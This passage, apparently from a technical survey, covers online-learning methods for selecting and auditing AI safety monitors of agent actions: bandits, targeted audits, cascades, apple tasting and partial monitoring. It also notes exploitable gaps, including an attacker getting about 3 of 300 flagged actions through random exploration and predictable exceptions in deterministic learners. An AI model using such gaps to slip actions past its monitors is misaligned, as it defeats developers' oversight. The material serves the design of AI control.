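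The regret bound follows from the same argument about total weight as for Hedge, with one change. The estimates can be much larger than 1, so Hoeffding's lemma no longer applies. Instead, the proof uses $e^{-x}\le1-x+x^2/2$, which holds for every $x\ge0$. In each round,

$$\ln\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}}\le-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_{t,i}\hat\ell_{t,i}+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_{t,i}\hat\ell_{t,i}^{\,2}.$$

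The first sum is exactly the loss that the learner suffered. In the second, candidate $i$ contributes $p_{t,i}\times p_{t,i}\times(\ell_{t,i}/p_{t,i})^2=\ell_{t,i}^2$ on average, so the expected sum is at most $N$. Adding up the rounds and comparing with the best candidate's weight, as before, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta TN}{2},$$

and the best learning rate, $\eta=\sqrt{2\ln N/(TN)}$, turns this into $\sqrt{2TN\ln N}$. The argument assumes that nobody adjusts the actions in response to the learner's draws.

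For 8 monitors and 10,000 actions, the bound is about 577, compared with 102 for Hedge. A factor of $\sqrt8$ comes from seeing only one of the eight losses for each action, and the remaining factor of 2 comes from the cruder inequality. The bound is uninformative in the running example. Even a learner that was wrong about every action would have a loss of 10 for the misses and 99.9 for the false alarms, so its regret would be about 107.

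We can tighten the regret bound because the second sum in the proof contains squared losses. A false alarm has a loss of 0.01, which is only 0.0001 when squared. With 10 harmful actions, one monitor's squared losses add up to at most about 11 over the whole run, or 88 for all eight monitors, compared with the 80,000 used in the proof above. Replacing $TN$ with 88 lowers the regret bound to $\sqrt{2\times88\times\ln8}\approx19$, at a learning rate of 0.22. To set that rate, the developer needs a rough idea of how many harmful actions to expect.

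Even then, the bound on total loss is 3 + 19 = 22, while never flagging anything gives a loss of 10. The learner gets too little evidence. If it chose among the monitors evenly, it would run each one on an average of only 1.25 of the 10 harmful actions, so it would not see most of the monitors' misses.

### Running a few monitors

A developer can also run some of the monitors on each action. Latypov and colleagues cite an earlier result by Seldin and colleagues, in which the learner sees the losses of $M$ out of $N$ candidates per round and its regret is of order $\sqrt{NT\log N/M}$. Running four monitors instead of one therefore halves the bound. They also cite a method by Yun and colleagues with the best possible rate, the larger of $\sqrt{NT/M}$ and $\sqrt{T\log N}$. The second term doesn't depend on $M$, so the gain levels off before the whole pool is running, at around four monitors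 for a pool of eight, although the formula leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

Latypov and colleagues' own problem is slightly different, because their candidates improve with training and the developer can train only $M$ of them per round. Their algorithm, M-LCB, computes an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of each candidate's loss. It trains the $M$ candidates with the best optimistic estimates, since any of them might turn out to be the best, and deploys the one among these with the best pessimistic estimate. This division would suit monitors that a developer keeps retraining, because a promising new monitor would get training data early but would not be deployed until its record justified it. The guarantee requires random losses and a known limit on how slowly each candidate learns, and both would be hard to establish for a monitor of rare harm.

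### Cascades and feedback graphs

Monitors often run in a *cascade*, starting with one that needs few resources and moving on to ones that need more. If choosing a monitor means running the cascade up to that point, choosing the fifth monitor also reveals the verdicts of the first four. Learning theorists describe this with a *feedback graph*, in which an arrow from candidate $i$ to candidate $j$ means that choosing $i$ also reveals the loss of $j$. The graph has arrows between all pairs of candidates under full information, and only an arrow from each candidate to itself under bandit feedback.

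Number the monitors from cheapest to most expensive. The learner sees the verdict of monitor $i$ whenever it chooses $i$ or anything more expensive, which happens with probability

$$q_{t,i}=p_{t,i}+p_{t,i+1}+\dots+p_{t,N}.$$

Dividing the observed loss by $q_{t,i}$ instead of $p_{t,i}$ again gives the right value on average. In the proof, $\sum_i p_{t,i}/q_{t,i}$ replaces $N$ as the bound on the second sum. If the learner chooses each of eight monitors with equal probability, the new bound is $1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac18\approx2.7$ instead of 8.

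However, the arrows point only one way, so a learner that has settled on the cheapest monitor gets almost no feedback on the most expensive one and might never notice that it's better. The developer can prevent this by running the whole cascade on a random 5% of the actions, whichever monitor the learner follows. The sum is then at most $\ln(1/0.05)/0.95\approx3.2$ in every round, and the regret bound falls from 577 to about 362.

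The random 5% is even more important in the usual kind of cascade, where the expensive monitor runs only on actions that the cheap one flags. Without the random 5%, the expensive monitor has zero probability of running on an action that the cheap one allows, and no reweighting can make up for that. Yet the main reason to pay for the expensive monitor is that it could catch harmful actions among those the cheap one allows.

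### Paying for true outcomes

So far the developer has known every true outcome. Now suppose that all 8 monitors run in shadow mode, but each true outcome requires an audit, and the budget covers about $m$ audits. The simplest plan is to audit each action independently with probability $\varepsilon=m/T$. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz analysed this plan in *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* (2005). On audited actions, the learner divides every monitor's loss by $\varepsilon$, and on the others it leaves the weights unchanged.

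The EXP3 proof carries over, with $1/\varepsilon$ in place of $N$. This gives $\sqrt{2T\ln N/\varepsilon}$, the form in which Karimi, Gürel and colleagues (2020), in *Online Active Model Selection for Pre-trained Classifiers*, report the result. In terms of the number of audits, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]\le T\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{m}}.$$

The bound per round, $\sqrt{2\ln N/m}$, depends on the number of audits and not on how many actions the agent takes. Halving the bound requires four times as many audits. The table compares the guarantees for the running example.

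| Monitors run on each action | True outcomes learned | Worst-case regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 | All 10,000 | 102 |
| Cascade up to the chosen one, and all 8 on a random 5% | All 10,000 | 362 |
| Only the chosen one | All 10,000 | 577 |
| All 8 | About 1,250, at random | 577 |
| All 8 | About 500, at random | 912 |

The third and fourth rows are equal because both developers see one eighth of the losses. The developer in the fourth row needs far fewer investigations, so shadow mode is the better use of money when audits cost more than monitor runs.

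The figure of 912 exceeds the possible maximum of 107 by even more than EXP3's did. Counting squared losses again reduces it to about 30, but that is still three times the loss from never flagging. Random audits work poorly here because only 10 of the 10,000 actions are harmful. On average, 500 audits find half of one, and with probability $0.95^{10}\approx0.60$ they find none. In that case the audits reveal false alarms but no misses, so a monitor that never flags anything looks perfect. If the audits find one harmful action, every monitor that allowed it is assigned an estimated loss of 1/0.05 = 20, which is twice the true loss from missing all 10. The developer would need about 2,600 random audits for a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful action.

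### Aiming the audits

A developer can find more harmful actions by using the monitors' verdicts to choose which actions to audit. Suppose that at least one of the 8 monitors flags 400 of the 10,000 actions, and that these include 9 of the 10 harmful ones. The developer audits all 400 and spends the remaining 100 audits on a random sample of the other 9,600. This finds at least 9 harmful actions, whereas 500 random audits would find 0.5 on average.

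The 400 audits are also enough to choose among the monitors. On the other 9,600 actions, all eight monitors gave the same verdict and so had the same loss, which cancels out of the regret. Hedge therefore has the same guarantee with these 400 audits as with all 10,000 true outcomes.

If the monitors disagreed on 4,000 actions, the developer could not audit them all and would have to sample. Some actions can have a higher chance of an audit than others, provided the learner divides the losses from each audit by the probability $q$ that the action would be audited, as in EXP3. Without this reweighting, the results can be badly wrong. Suppose the developer favours monitor A and mostly audits actions that A flagged. Those audits reveal A's false alarms and other monitors' misses, but none of A's own misses, so without reweighting A looks better on misses than it is. If the developer never audits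 an action that A allowed, reweighting doesn't help either, because there are no observed losses from those actions to reweight.

Reweighting adds variance. For a loss $\ell$ and audit probability $q$, the variance of the estimate is $\ell^2(1/q-1)$, which is large when $q$ is small. In the example, one harmful action remains among the 9,600 that all the monitors allowed, and each of these has about a 1% chance of an audit. The audits will almost certainly miss the harmful one, and the developer will then estimate 9 harmful actions in total. About one time in a hundred, an audit finds it, and the estimate jumps to 9 + 96 = 105. The estimates average to the correct 10 over many repetitions, but no single run produces that number.

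A graded suspicion score lets the developer allocate audits more finely. The estimate of the number of harmful actions has the lowest variance when each action's audit probability is proportional to the square root of its chance of being harmful. An action that is 100 times as likely to be harmful as another should therefore be audited 10 times as often. But if the suspicion score comes from the monitors being tested, it will be low for the actions that they all miss. Setting a minimum audit probability for every action gives some protection, but not much, because with 100 audits for 9,600 actions the minimum can't be higher than about 1%.

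### Model Picker

Karimi and colleagues turned disagreement into a rule with a proof. Their algorithm, Model Picker, chooses among classifiers that are already trained, and pays for the correct label of some of the items that it sees. Applied to monitors, it works as follows:

1. The learner adds up the weights of the monitors that flag the action, as a share $w$ of the total weight. The share that allows it is $1-w$.
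2. If all the monitors agree, there is no audit.
3. Otherwise, the learner orders an audit with probability $w(1-w)$, or with a minimum probability that falls over time if that is higher.
4. After an audit, it divides each monitor's loss by the audit probability and updates the weights as in Hedge, with a falling learning rate.

An even split of the weight leads to an audit one time in four, and a 90 to 10 split about one time in eleven. The product $w(1-w)$ is the variance of the loss across the weighted monitors if the action turns out to be harmful. Karimi and colleagues show that the regret from skipping an update is proportional to this variance. Audits automatically become rarer as the weight concentrates on one monitor.

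The regret bound is $2\sqrt{2T\ln N}$, or about 408 for 8 monitors and 10,000 actions, where every mistake counts as 1. It has no term for the number of audits, which Karimi and colleagues bound separately by $5\sqrt{T\ln N}+2L^*$, where $L^*$ is the number of mistakes by the best candidate. If the monitors disagreed on all 10,000 actions and the best monitor made 102 mistakes, as in the running example, the learner would order at most about 925 audits on average. It can order far more when all the candidates are poor, because a large $L^*$ keeps the weights spread out.

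In experiments, Model Picker saved labels, but how many depended on the dataset. Karimi and colleagues drew long streams of items from four datasets and measured how many labels each method needed to find the most accurate classifier with high confidence. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Model Picker needed labels for 13% of the stream to pick the best of 102 classifiers with 90% confidence. The best competing method needed 2.5 times as many labels on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, another image dataset, but 1.2 times as many on a dataset of emotions in text conversations. The eight classifiers in the emotion test were successive versions of one team's competition entry, with accuracies between 88% and 92%. A developer's own monitors may well resemble that pool more than a public collection of image classifiers whose accuracies range from 50% to 82%.

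The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. For random streams, the probability of naming the wrong candidate after $T$ rounds is at most $N e^{-0.18\lambda\sqrt{T\ln N}}$, where $\lambda$ measures how clearly the best candidate beats its closest rival. With 8 monitors and 10,000 rounds, getting this bound below 5% requires a $\lambda$ of about 0.2. Even if the best monitor were right every time it disagreed with another, it would need to be about 20 percentage points more accurate than every other monitor.

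Two features of Model Picker limit its use for safety. Its proofs assume that all mistakes are equally bad, so they don't cover a loss in which a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Step 2 also rules out audits of unanimous verdicts. That makes sense for ranking the candidates, as in the example with 400 audits, but the audits then never find a harmful action that every monitor allows. To put an upper bound on the miss rate, the developer has to separately audit actions that no monitor flagged.

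### Active selection of language models

Later work applied the same idea to language models, whose answers can be partly right. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) starts with a fixed set of questions and every model's recorded answers. Its method, Select-LLM, keeps a probability that each model is the best. It obtains the reference answer (here a correct answer written by a reliable source) to the question on which the answers of the models most likely to be best differ most. Then it multiplies each model's probability by $e^{s/\tau}$, where $s$ is the similarity of the model's answer to the reference answer and $\tau$ is a constant. This is Hedge's update, with $1-s$ as the loss and $1/\tau$ as the learning rate.

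Durmazkeser and colleagues tested Select-LLM on 23 datasets with 156 models in all. It identified the best model for a dataset with 14.9% to 81.8% fewer requested answers than the strongest alternative. A simpler rule, which requests answers where the models agree least, led on six datasets, but only within the first 16% of the budget.

However, a developer who stopped early could have ended up with a model well short of the best one. Durmazkeser and colleagues also report the 95th percentile of the gap between the selected model and the best one, which shows how large the gap was in unlucky runs. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this gap was 14.4% at the budget where Select-LLM found the best model 70% of the time, compared with 2.4% when the same number of labels were chosen at random. Select-LLM's gap had fallen to 2.2% by the time it found the best model 80% of the time.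 GSM8K is an exception, since Select-LLM had the smallest gap in 64 of 92 comparisons across all datasets and budgets, but an average saving in labels gives little assurance to a developer with a single run and a small budget.

Select-LLM has no proven guarantee. It also picks its questions deterministically, so the questions it skips had no chance of selection, and reweighting can't turn its scores into an unbiased estimate of overall accuracy. It can therefore choose a model without fairly measuring how good that model is, which is a limitation for monitors because developers often have to report how good they are.

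### How much it helps to score everyone

Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026) measured the value of scoring the whole pool directly in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*. In their problem, a learner sends each incoming prompt to one of several language models. Different models are good at different prompts, so the learner uses a numerical description of the prompt to predict which model will answer best. It can request feedback only $m$ times in $T$ rounds. Each request can cover the current prompt or any earlier one, and the algorithm picks the prompt whose feedback would add most to what it has already learned.

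Wei and colleagues prove that if each audit scores all $K$ models, regret grows at most like $dT/\sqrt m$, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the length of the prompt's description. If each audit scores only the model that answered, the bound grows by a factor of $\sqrt K$. They also prove that when all models are scored, no algorithm can beat $T\sqrt{d/m}$ by more than a constant factor. So in that case, choosing the audits cleverly can't improve on the $1/\sqrt m$ rate, which also appears in the bound for random audits.

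The next table gives Wei and colleagues' results on Nectar, a dataset of prompts with answers from several models and ratings by GPT-4. The experiment used six models and ran for 60,000 rounds. "Look-back" is their method of choosing among earlier prompts, and "current only" is a baseline that always gets feedback on the current prompt.

| Payments for feedback | All six scored: look-back | All six scored: current only | Chosen model scored: look-back | Chosen model scored: current only |
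|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 673 | 632 | 3,583 | 3,790 |
| 2,000 | 441 | 408 | 3,084 | 3,580 |
| 5,000 | 214 | 219 | 2,296 | 3,021 |
| 10,000 | 128 | 129 | 1,839 | 2,538 |
| 20,000 | 74 | 76 | 1,568 | 2,091 |

Scoring all six models on each prompt reduced regret far more than choosing the prompts well. With 1,000 scored prompts, it cut regret to less than a fifth of what scoring one model per prompt gave. Part of the gain came from having six times as many scores. But those 6,000 scores gave a regret of 673, while 10,000 scores from one model per prompt gave 1,839. Scores for the same prompt are more useful because they compare the models directly.

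Looking back helped when only the chosen model received a score, but hardly helped when all six did. With all six scored, Wei and colleagues' method does slightly worse than the baseline in this table with 1,000 or 2,000 payments and only marginally better with more, although they write that it consistently outperforms the baseline.

The case for scoring every candidate is even stronger for safety monitors, because one audit of an agent's action scores all 8 monitors with no extra work, whereas rating six essays takes about six times the work of rating one. Audits also work well after the fact, because an investigator can go through a log of last week's actions and choose the most instructive ones. The log has to contain everything the investigator would need, including the monitors' verdicts.

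### Choosing a committee

Shadow mode also lets a developer combine the candidates' verdicts, which can work better than using the best single candidate. If three monitors each catch 80% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, a majority vote catches 89.6%. Hedge's guarantee is relative to the best single monitor, so it doesn't ensure that Hedge will perform as well as a good combination.

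Liu and Etesami (2025), in *Online Mixture of Experts*, designed two algorithms whose regret is measured against the best committee. Both run every candidate and score every answer. The first starts with the whole pool and estimates each member's accuracy, with a margin of error. Once some members' margins lie entirely below others', it removes those members if the vote would be at least as accurate without them. The second keeps every member but gives them unequal votes. For a two-way choice such as "flag" or "allow", the best weight for an independent member with accuracy $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A monitor with 90% accuracy would get a weight of 2.2 and one with 70% accuracy would get 0.85, so one 90% monitor would outvote two 70% monitors.

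With nine language models answering GSM8K questions, the weighted vote reached 92.7% accuracy, equal to the best that Liu and Etesami calculated for that pool. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the elimination method found the best three-model committee from a pool of five, which had 81.0% accuracy. The comparison algorithms reached 60.4% and 66.4%. Because they were general-purpose methods for choosing among many options, they were easier to beat than Hedge or the best single model would have been.

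These calculations multiply the members' individual accuracies, which is correct only if their errors are independent. The target itself comes from this formula, although Liu and Etesami argue that their guarantees hold even when errors are correlated, because the algorithms use only individual accuracies. If the three monitors in the example all missed the same 20% of harmful actions, the vote would catch 80%, but the formula would still give 89.6%. Monitors built on the same language model, or trained on the same examples of misuse, could easily miss the same actions. A developer with audited records can check the formula's result by counting how often the vote was right.

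### Safety filters

The experiments by Karimi, Durmazkeser, Wei, Liu and their colleagues involved image labels, sensor readings and answers to questions. Mistakes were common in all of them, so even a few labels provided plenty of evidence. None of the experiments tested a pool of safety monitors on rare harm.

Some work is closer to that problem. *MrGuard* (2025), which presents a multilingual guardrail (a filter that checks what goes into or comes out of a model), cites *Aegis*, whose full title describes "online adaptive" content moderation with an "ensemble" of language models. *LiSA* (2026) observes that developers specify most guardrails before deployment and leave them largely fixed afterwards. It adds that retraining suits this setting badly because failures are sparse and feedback consists of occasional reports from users. *LiSA* uses those reports to improve one guardrail without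 retraining it, but does not choose among several.

User reports are cheaper than audits and, unlike random audits, they concentrate on things that went wrong. But Model Picker corrects for uneven sampling by dividing by the probability of learning the true outcome, and nobody knows the probability that a user will notice a harm and report it. It is presumably high for an insulting reply and low for a subtle flaw in generated code. A learner that treated reports like random audits would favour monitors that catch the harms users notice. The developer could measure this effect by auditing a random sample of unreported actions, but with harm as rare as in the running example, a few hundred actions would usually contain no harmful ones.

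## Outcomes hidden by blocking or delay

The guarantees so far assume that an investigator can always find out the true outcome, even for an action that a monitor blocked. If that is impossible, the developer's decisions determine which outcomes are observed, so those observed are no longer a representative sample of all outcomes.

### What each verdict hides

| | Action was harmful | Action was harmless |
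|---|---|---|
| **Flagged and blocked** | never seen | never seen |
| **Allowed** | seen when the harm appears, if anyone notices it | looks the same as harm that has not appeared yet |

The top row is a problem because the developer can't tell a prevented harm from a false alarm. Suppose the developer in the running example has always acted on the best monitor, which blocks 108 of the 10,000 actions, 8 harmful and 100 harmless. The developer then sees outcomes only for the 9,892 allowed actions, 2 of which are harmful. On those actions, the best monitor has 2 misses and no false alarms, and so does a monitor that never flags anything. But the best monitor's true loss is 3, and the other's is 10. Collecting more data of this kind wouldn't help, because the two monitors differ only on the blocked actions.

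Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*, where outcomes can be observed only for cases that an earlier decision let through. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend. If a court keeps someone in prison because of the prediction, nobody learns whether the prediction was right. The problem gets worse when people decide for reasons that aren't recorded. Suppose human reviewers look through the 108 blocked actions, release the 50 that seem safest, and see no harm. This is weak evidence about the other 58, since the reviewers may have held back all 8 harmful ones for unrecorded reasons. Releasing actions at random avoids this, because the probability of release is known and the learner can divide by it, as it does with audits.

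Which outcomes stay hidden depends on what a flag triggers. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) describes fraud checks in which flagged transactions are investigated, and only an investigation reveals at once whether a transaction was genuine. A developer whose flags lead to investigations likewise sees its false alarms but not its misses.

### Apple tasting

In *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) studied a learner that accepts or rejects each item and gets feedback only on the items it accepts. The term "apple tasting" comes from a buyer who has to bite into an apple to find out whether it is rotten. For a monitor that blocks the actions it flags, tasting means allowing an action, and a rotten apple is a harmful one.

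In the simplest case, one of 8 monitors is perfect, all 8 run in shadow mode, and any harm from an allowed action shows immediately. With full information, halving makes at most 3 mistakes. Under one-sided feedback, where the learner sees outcomes only for allowed actions, it can repeat the same mistake indefinitely. If the majority wrongly flags some kind of harmless action, the learner blocks that kind every time and never finds out that it is harmless.

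The remedy in the journal version, *Apple Tasting* (2000), is to make random exceptions. When halving's verdict is "allow", the learner allows the action. When it is "flag", the learner still allows the action with a small probability $p$. Let $M_1$ be the largest number of misses that the underlying method can make under full information, and $M_2$ the largest number of false alarms. The learner's mistakes then come from three places:

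- The underlying method's own misses are visible at once, so there are at most $M_1$.
- Each time the method wrongly flags a harmless action, the learner discovers the error with probability $p$. A discovery takes $1/p$ such errors on average, so the learner blocks at most $M_2/p$ harmless actions.
- The exceptions let through at most $pT$ harmful actions.

The sum is smallest at $p=\sqrt{M_2/T}$, which gives the bound that Raman and colleagues restate:

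$$M_1+2\sqrt{TM_2}.$$

For the halving algorithm, $M_1$ and $M_2$ are at most 3, so over 10,000 actions the limit on mistakes rises from 3 to about 349. The learner allows 1.7% of the actions it would otherwise block.

Most of those 349 mistakes can't occur in the running example. The $pT$ term covers the case where nearly every action is harmful, but only 10 are, so the exceptions let through at most 0.17 harmful actions on average. The learner also blocks up to 173 harmless actions, each adding 0.01 to the loss. Halving itself misses up to 3 harmful actions, so the total expected loss is at most about 4.9, less than half the loss from never flagging. This bound requires one of the monitors to be perfect.

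A different rule avoids random exceptions. Raman and colleagues prove that for any finite pool with a perfect member, the number of mistakes can stay below a fixed limit forever. With 8 monitors, the learner allows an action whenever at least one remaining monitor allows it, and discards every monitor that allowed a harmful one. It never blocks a harmless action, because the perfect monitor stays in the pool. Each mistake is visible and removes at least one monitor, so there can be at most 7, however long the agent runs. That is far fewer than under the rule with random exceptions, but all 7 are misses. When misses count for more than blocked harmless actions, the guarantee is therefore worse, with a possible loss of 7 instead of 4.9.

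*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) settled an open question by showing that larger classes of rules can also be learned without randomness, whenever one of the rules is perfect and learning is possible at all. A deterministic learner still has to allow some suspicious actions, and an attacker who knows the algorithm can work out which ones.

If no monitor is perfect, the developer needs a version of Hedge. Raman and colleagues call theirs EXP4.AT. Let $a$ be the share of the total weight on monitors that allow the action. The learner allows it with probability $(1-\eta)a+\eta$, where $\eta$ is also the learning rate. It then reweights the losses as with random audits, treating every action that runs as an audited one. With $\eta=\sqrt{\ln N/(2T)}$ and every mistake counting as 1, the expected regret is at most

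$$3\sqrt{T\ln N}.$$

For 8 monitors and 10,000 actions, this bound is about 433, compared with 102 for Hedge. Both grow as $\sqrt T$, so hiding one row of the table raises the bound by only a constant factor of about 4.

### Exploring when the action may be harmful

The guarantee requires sometimes allowing actions that look dangerous. In this example $\eta$ is about 0.01, so an action that all eight monitors flag still goes through about one time in 100. An attacker who submits 300 such actions can expect about 3 to run.

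Whether that is acceptable depends on the worst thing an action can do. The regret bound adds up losses, which makes sense if one miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, but much less sense if a miss could destroy a company's only copy of its records. The developer could rescale the losses so that this catastrophe has a loss of 1 and a false alarm has a loss close to 0, but a regret bound of 433 would then allow hundreds of catastrophes. The developer should not explore at all with actions like these, and has to accept that their outcomes will stay hidden whenever a monitor flags them.

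A compromise is to explore only with reversible actions, such as edits to a folder with a backup. The results then show how reliable the monitors are on those actions, but the monitors may be more or less reliable on irreversible ones.

The developer may also have some choice about which case to risk. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies a learner that has the whole set of cases from the start and picks the order, like a company deciding which applicants to interview. If one rule in the class is perfect, this freedom allows regret to grow at a rate of $\log n$ or slower, where $n$ is the number of cases, for some classes that are neither trivially easy nor hard enough to force $\sqrt n$ growth. If no rule is perfect, regret still grows like $\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, for any learnable class. The results count all mistakes equally, so they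 don't cover trying the least dangerous actions first, which is the more obvious use of this freedom.

Developers can estimate what a blocked action would have done in two ways without running it for real. In *sandboxed replay*, the developer runs the action in an isolated copy of the agent's environment and looks at the result. This works well for a command that deletes files, but less well for an email to a real person or for code that does its damage a month later. In *human review*, someone reads the blocked action and judges what it would have done.

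Errors in these substitutes don't affect all monitors equally. When a replay fails to reproduce harm, the error favours permissive monitors. Suppose replay fails to reproduce 3 of the 8 harms that the best monitor blocked. The learner counts those 3 correct flags as false alarms, which raises the best monitor's measured loss only from 3 to 3.03. But the monitor that never flags anything now appears to have missed 7 harmful actions instead of 10.

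A system can also use the random exceptions of apple tasting to choose which cases to send to a human. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) used one of Helmbold and colleagues' algorithms to decide when to trust an automatic labelling rule and when to ask an expert. When some of the rule's labels were much more common than others, the standard exploration rate was too low, and the system had to ask the expert more often. The labels from monitors of rare harm are similarly imbalanced.

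### Partial monitoring

Apple tasting is a special case of *partial monitoring*, a general theory of how the feedback a learner sees determines how fast its regret must grow. (The name is unrelated to AI monitors.) Two matrices define a game. The *loss matrix* $L$ gives the loss $L_{ij}$ of the learner's choice $i$ under outcome $j$, and the *feedback matrix* $H$ gives the signal $H_{ij}$ the learner receives. The learner knows both matrices in advance, but in each round it sees only the signal.

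As an example, take the actions that monitor A flags and monitor B allows. The learner can follow A and block the action, or follow B and let it run. With rows for A and B, and columns for harmful and harmless actions,

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.01\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad H=\begin{pmatrix}\text{blocked}&\text{blocked}\\\text{harm}&\text{no harm}\end{pmatrix}.$$

*Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) proved that with finitely many choices and outcomes, only four growth rates are possible, apart from logarithmic factors. Its proof for adversarial outcomes left out "degenerate" games, which include those where some option can tie for best but is never the only best one. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) covered these as well. The rates below are for the best possible algorithm on its worst sequence.

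| Class | Regret grows like | 100 times as many rounds multiply regret by | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | zero | – | one choice is best whatever happens |
| Easy | $T^{1/2}$ | 10 | locally observable |
| Hard | $T^{2/3}$ | about 22 | globally but not locally observable |
| Hopeless | $T$ | 100 | not globally observable |

The conditions concern choices that compete with each other. Each choice is best for a certain range of outcome frequencies, and two choices are *neighbours* if their ranges share a border. To find the best choice, the learner has to estimate the difference in loss between neighbours. A game is *globally observable* if the signals make this possible for every pair of neighbours $a$ and $b$. Formally, there must be a number $v(c,s)$ for every choice $c$ and signal $s$, such that for every outcome $j$

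$$\sum_c v(c,H_{cj})=L_{aj}-L_{bj}.$$

A learner that makes choice $c$ with probability $p_c$ and sees signal $s$ can then use $v(c,s)/p_c$ as its estimate, which is correct on average for the same reason as in EXP3. The game is *locally observable* if the numbers $v(c,s)$ can be zero for every choice $c$ except $a$, $b$ and any others that are equally good on the border between $a$ and $b$.

The two conditions lead to different rates because gathering evidence adds a different amount of regret under each. In a locally observable game, the learner gathers evidence by making choices that might be the best ones. If $a$ and $b$ differ by $\Delta$ per round, telling them apart takes about $1/\Delta^2$ rounds, each adding about $\Delta$ of regret, for a total of about $1/\Delta$. The worst case is a gap of about $1/\sqrt T$, which gives regret of about $\sqrt T$.

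In a hard game, the learner has to make a clearly inferior choice to learn anything. Paid audits show where the $2/3$ comes from. With $m$ random audits, the regret bound was $T\sqrt{2\ln N/m}$. If each audit also adds 1 to the loss, the total is

$$T\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{m}}+m.$$

The bound is smallest when the number of audits, $m$, is proportional to $T^{2/3}$, where $T$ is the number of actions, and its minimum grows at the same rate. For 8 monitors and 10,000 actions, the best number of audits is about 470, which gives a bound of about 1,411.

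*Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) extends the same three growing rates beyond games with a finite list of outcomes, to losses that are linear functions of a vector. Regret can also grow more slowly than the table suggests when outcomes aren't adversarial. Bartók and colleagues show that regret of about $\sqrt T$ is possible even in hard games if the outcomes are random and satisfy an extra condition.

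### Two monitor-selection games

With only two outcomes, a choice either reveals which one occurred or reveals nothing. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) uses this to classify games with a test that can be done by hand. The first step is to list, in order of $q$, the choices that are best for some range of $q$, where $q$ is the share of actions that are harmful. If the list has only one choice, the game is trivial. If it has several, the game is easy when every adjacent pair includes a choice that reveals the outcome, hard when some adjacent pair does not but another choice reveals it, and hopeless when no choice reveals it.

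In **Game 1**, harm shows when the action runs. It uses the matrices for A and B above. Following A has an average loss of $0.01(1-q)$, and following B has an average loss of $q$. These are equal at $q=0.01/1.01\approx0.0099$. B is better when $q$ is lower and A when it is higher, so they are neighbours. Following B reveals the outcome, so the game is easy. The formal condition gives the same answer, because A's loss minus B's is $-1$ for a harmful action and $0.01$ for a harmless one, and setting $v(\text{B},\text{harm})=-1$, $v(\text{B},\text{no harm})=0.01$ and $v(\text{A},\text{blocked})=0$ reproduces these differences. The game stays easy if we include the actions that B flags and A allows, because the learner sees those outcomes when it follows A.

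**Game 2: harm shows only if someone investigates.** Now suppose that the agent writes code that customers take away, so the developer never learns what an allowed piece of code did. The learner has a third option, which is to hold the code for an investigation at a cost of $c$:

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.01\\1&0\\c&c\end{pmatrix},\qquad H=\begin{pmatrix}\text{blocked}&\text{blocked}\\\text{allowed}&\text{allowed}\\\text{harm}&\text{no harm}\end{pmatrix}.$$

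The game's class depends on $c$, the loss from an investigation. At the point where A and B are equally good, each has an average loss of 0.0099. If $c$ is above 0.0099, investigating is never the best choice, so A and B are neighbours. Neither reveals anything, so the game is hard. If $c$ is positive but below 0.0099, investigating is the best choice for shares of harm around 0.0099. It then lies between A and B, and every adjacent pair includes it, so the game is easy. If $c$ is zero, the game is trivial.

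Lattimore and Szepesvári give a spam filter as an example with the same structure. In their example, both kinds of error carry a loss of 1, and the game is hard if getting information carries a loss of more than 1/2. The threshold in Game 2 is about 50 times lower, because a developer who is unsure can block the code and risk only the loss from a false alarm. An investigation that takes an engineer an hour will usually cost more than that threshold, so Game 2 is normally hard.

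Without the third option in Game 2, the developer can't tell whether A or B is better, however many verdicts it records, unless a further assumption about the candidates' errors lets it infer the better one from their verdicts. *Sequential Decision Problems with Weak Feedback* (Verma, 2021) makes such an assumption.

### Late outcomes

Harm from an allowed action can also appear late. Suppose the true outcome of each action arrives only after $d$ further rounds. A simple solution is to run $d+1$ separate copies of Hedge, unchanged, and use them in turn. *Online Estimation via Offline Estimation* (2024) credits this method to Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002) and several later papers. The first copy handles rounds 1, $d+2$, $2d+3$ and so on, and the second handles rounds 2, $d+3$, $2d+4$ and so on. The outcome of a copy's previous round arrives before its next turn, so each copy runs as it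 would without delay.

Each copy handles about $T/(d+1)$ rounds, so Hedge's bound limits its regret to

$$\sqrt{\frac{T}{d+1}\cdot\frac{\ln N}{2}}.$$

This is relative to the candidate that was best on that copy's own rounds. The best candidate overall can't have a lower total loss than these separate winners, so the sum of the copies' bounds also limits the regret against it. Adding up $d+1$ copies gives

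$$\hat L-L^*\le(d+1)\sqrt{\frac{T}{d+1}\cdot\frac{\ln N}{2}}=\sqrt{\frac{(d+1)\,T\ln N}{2}}.$$

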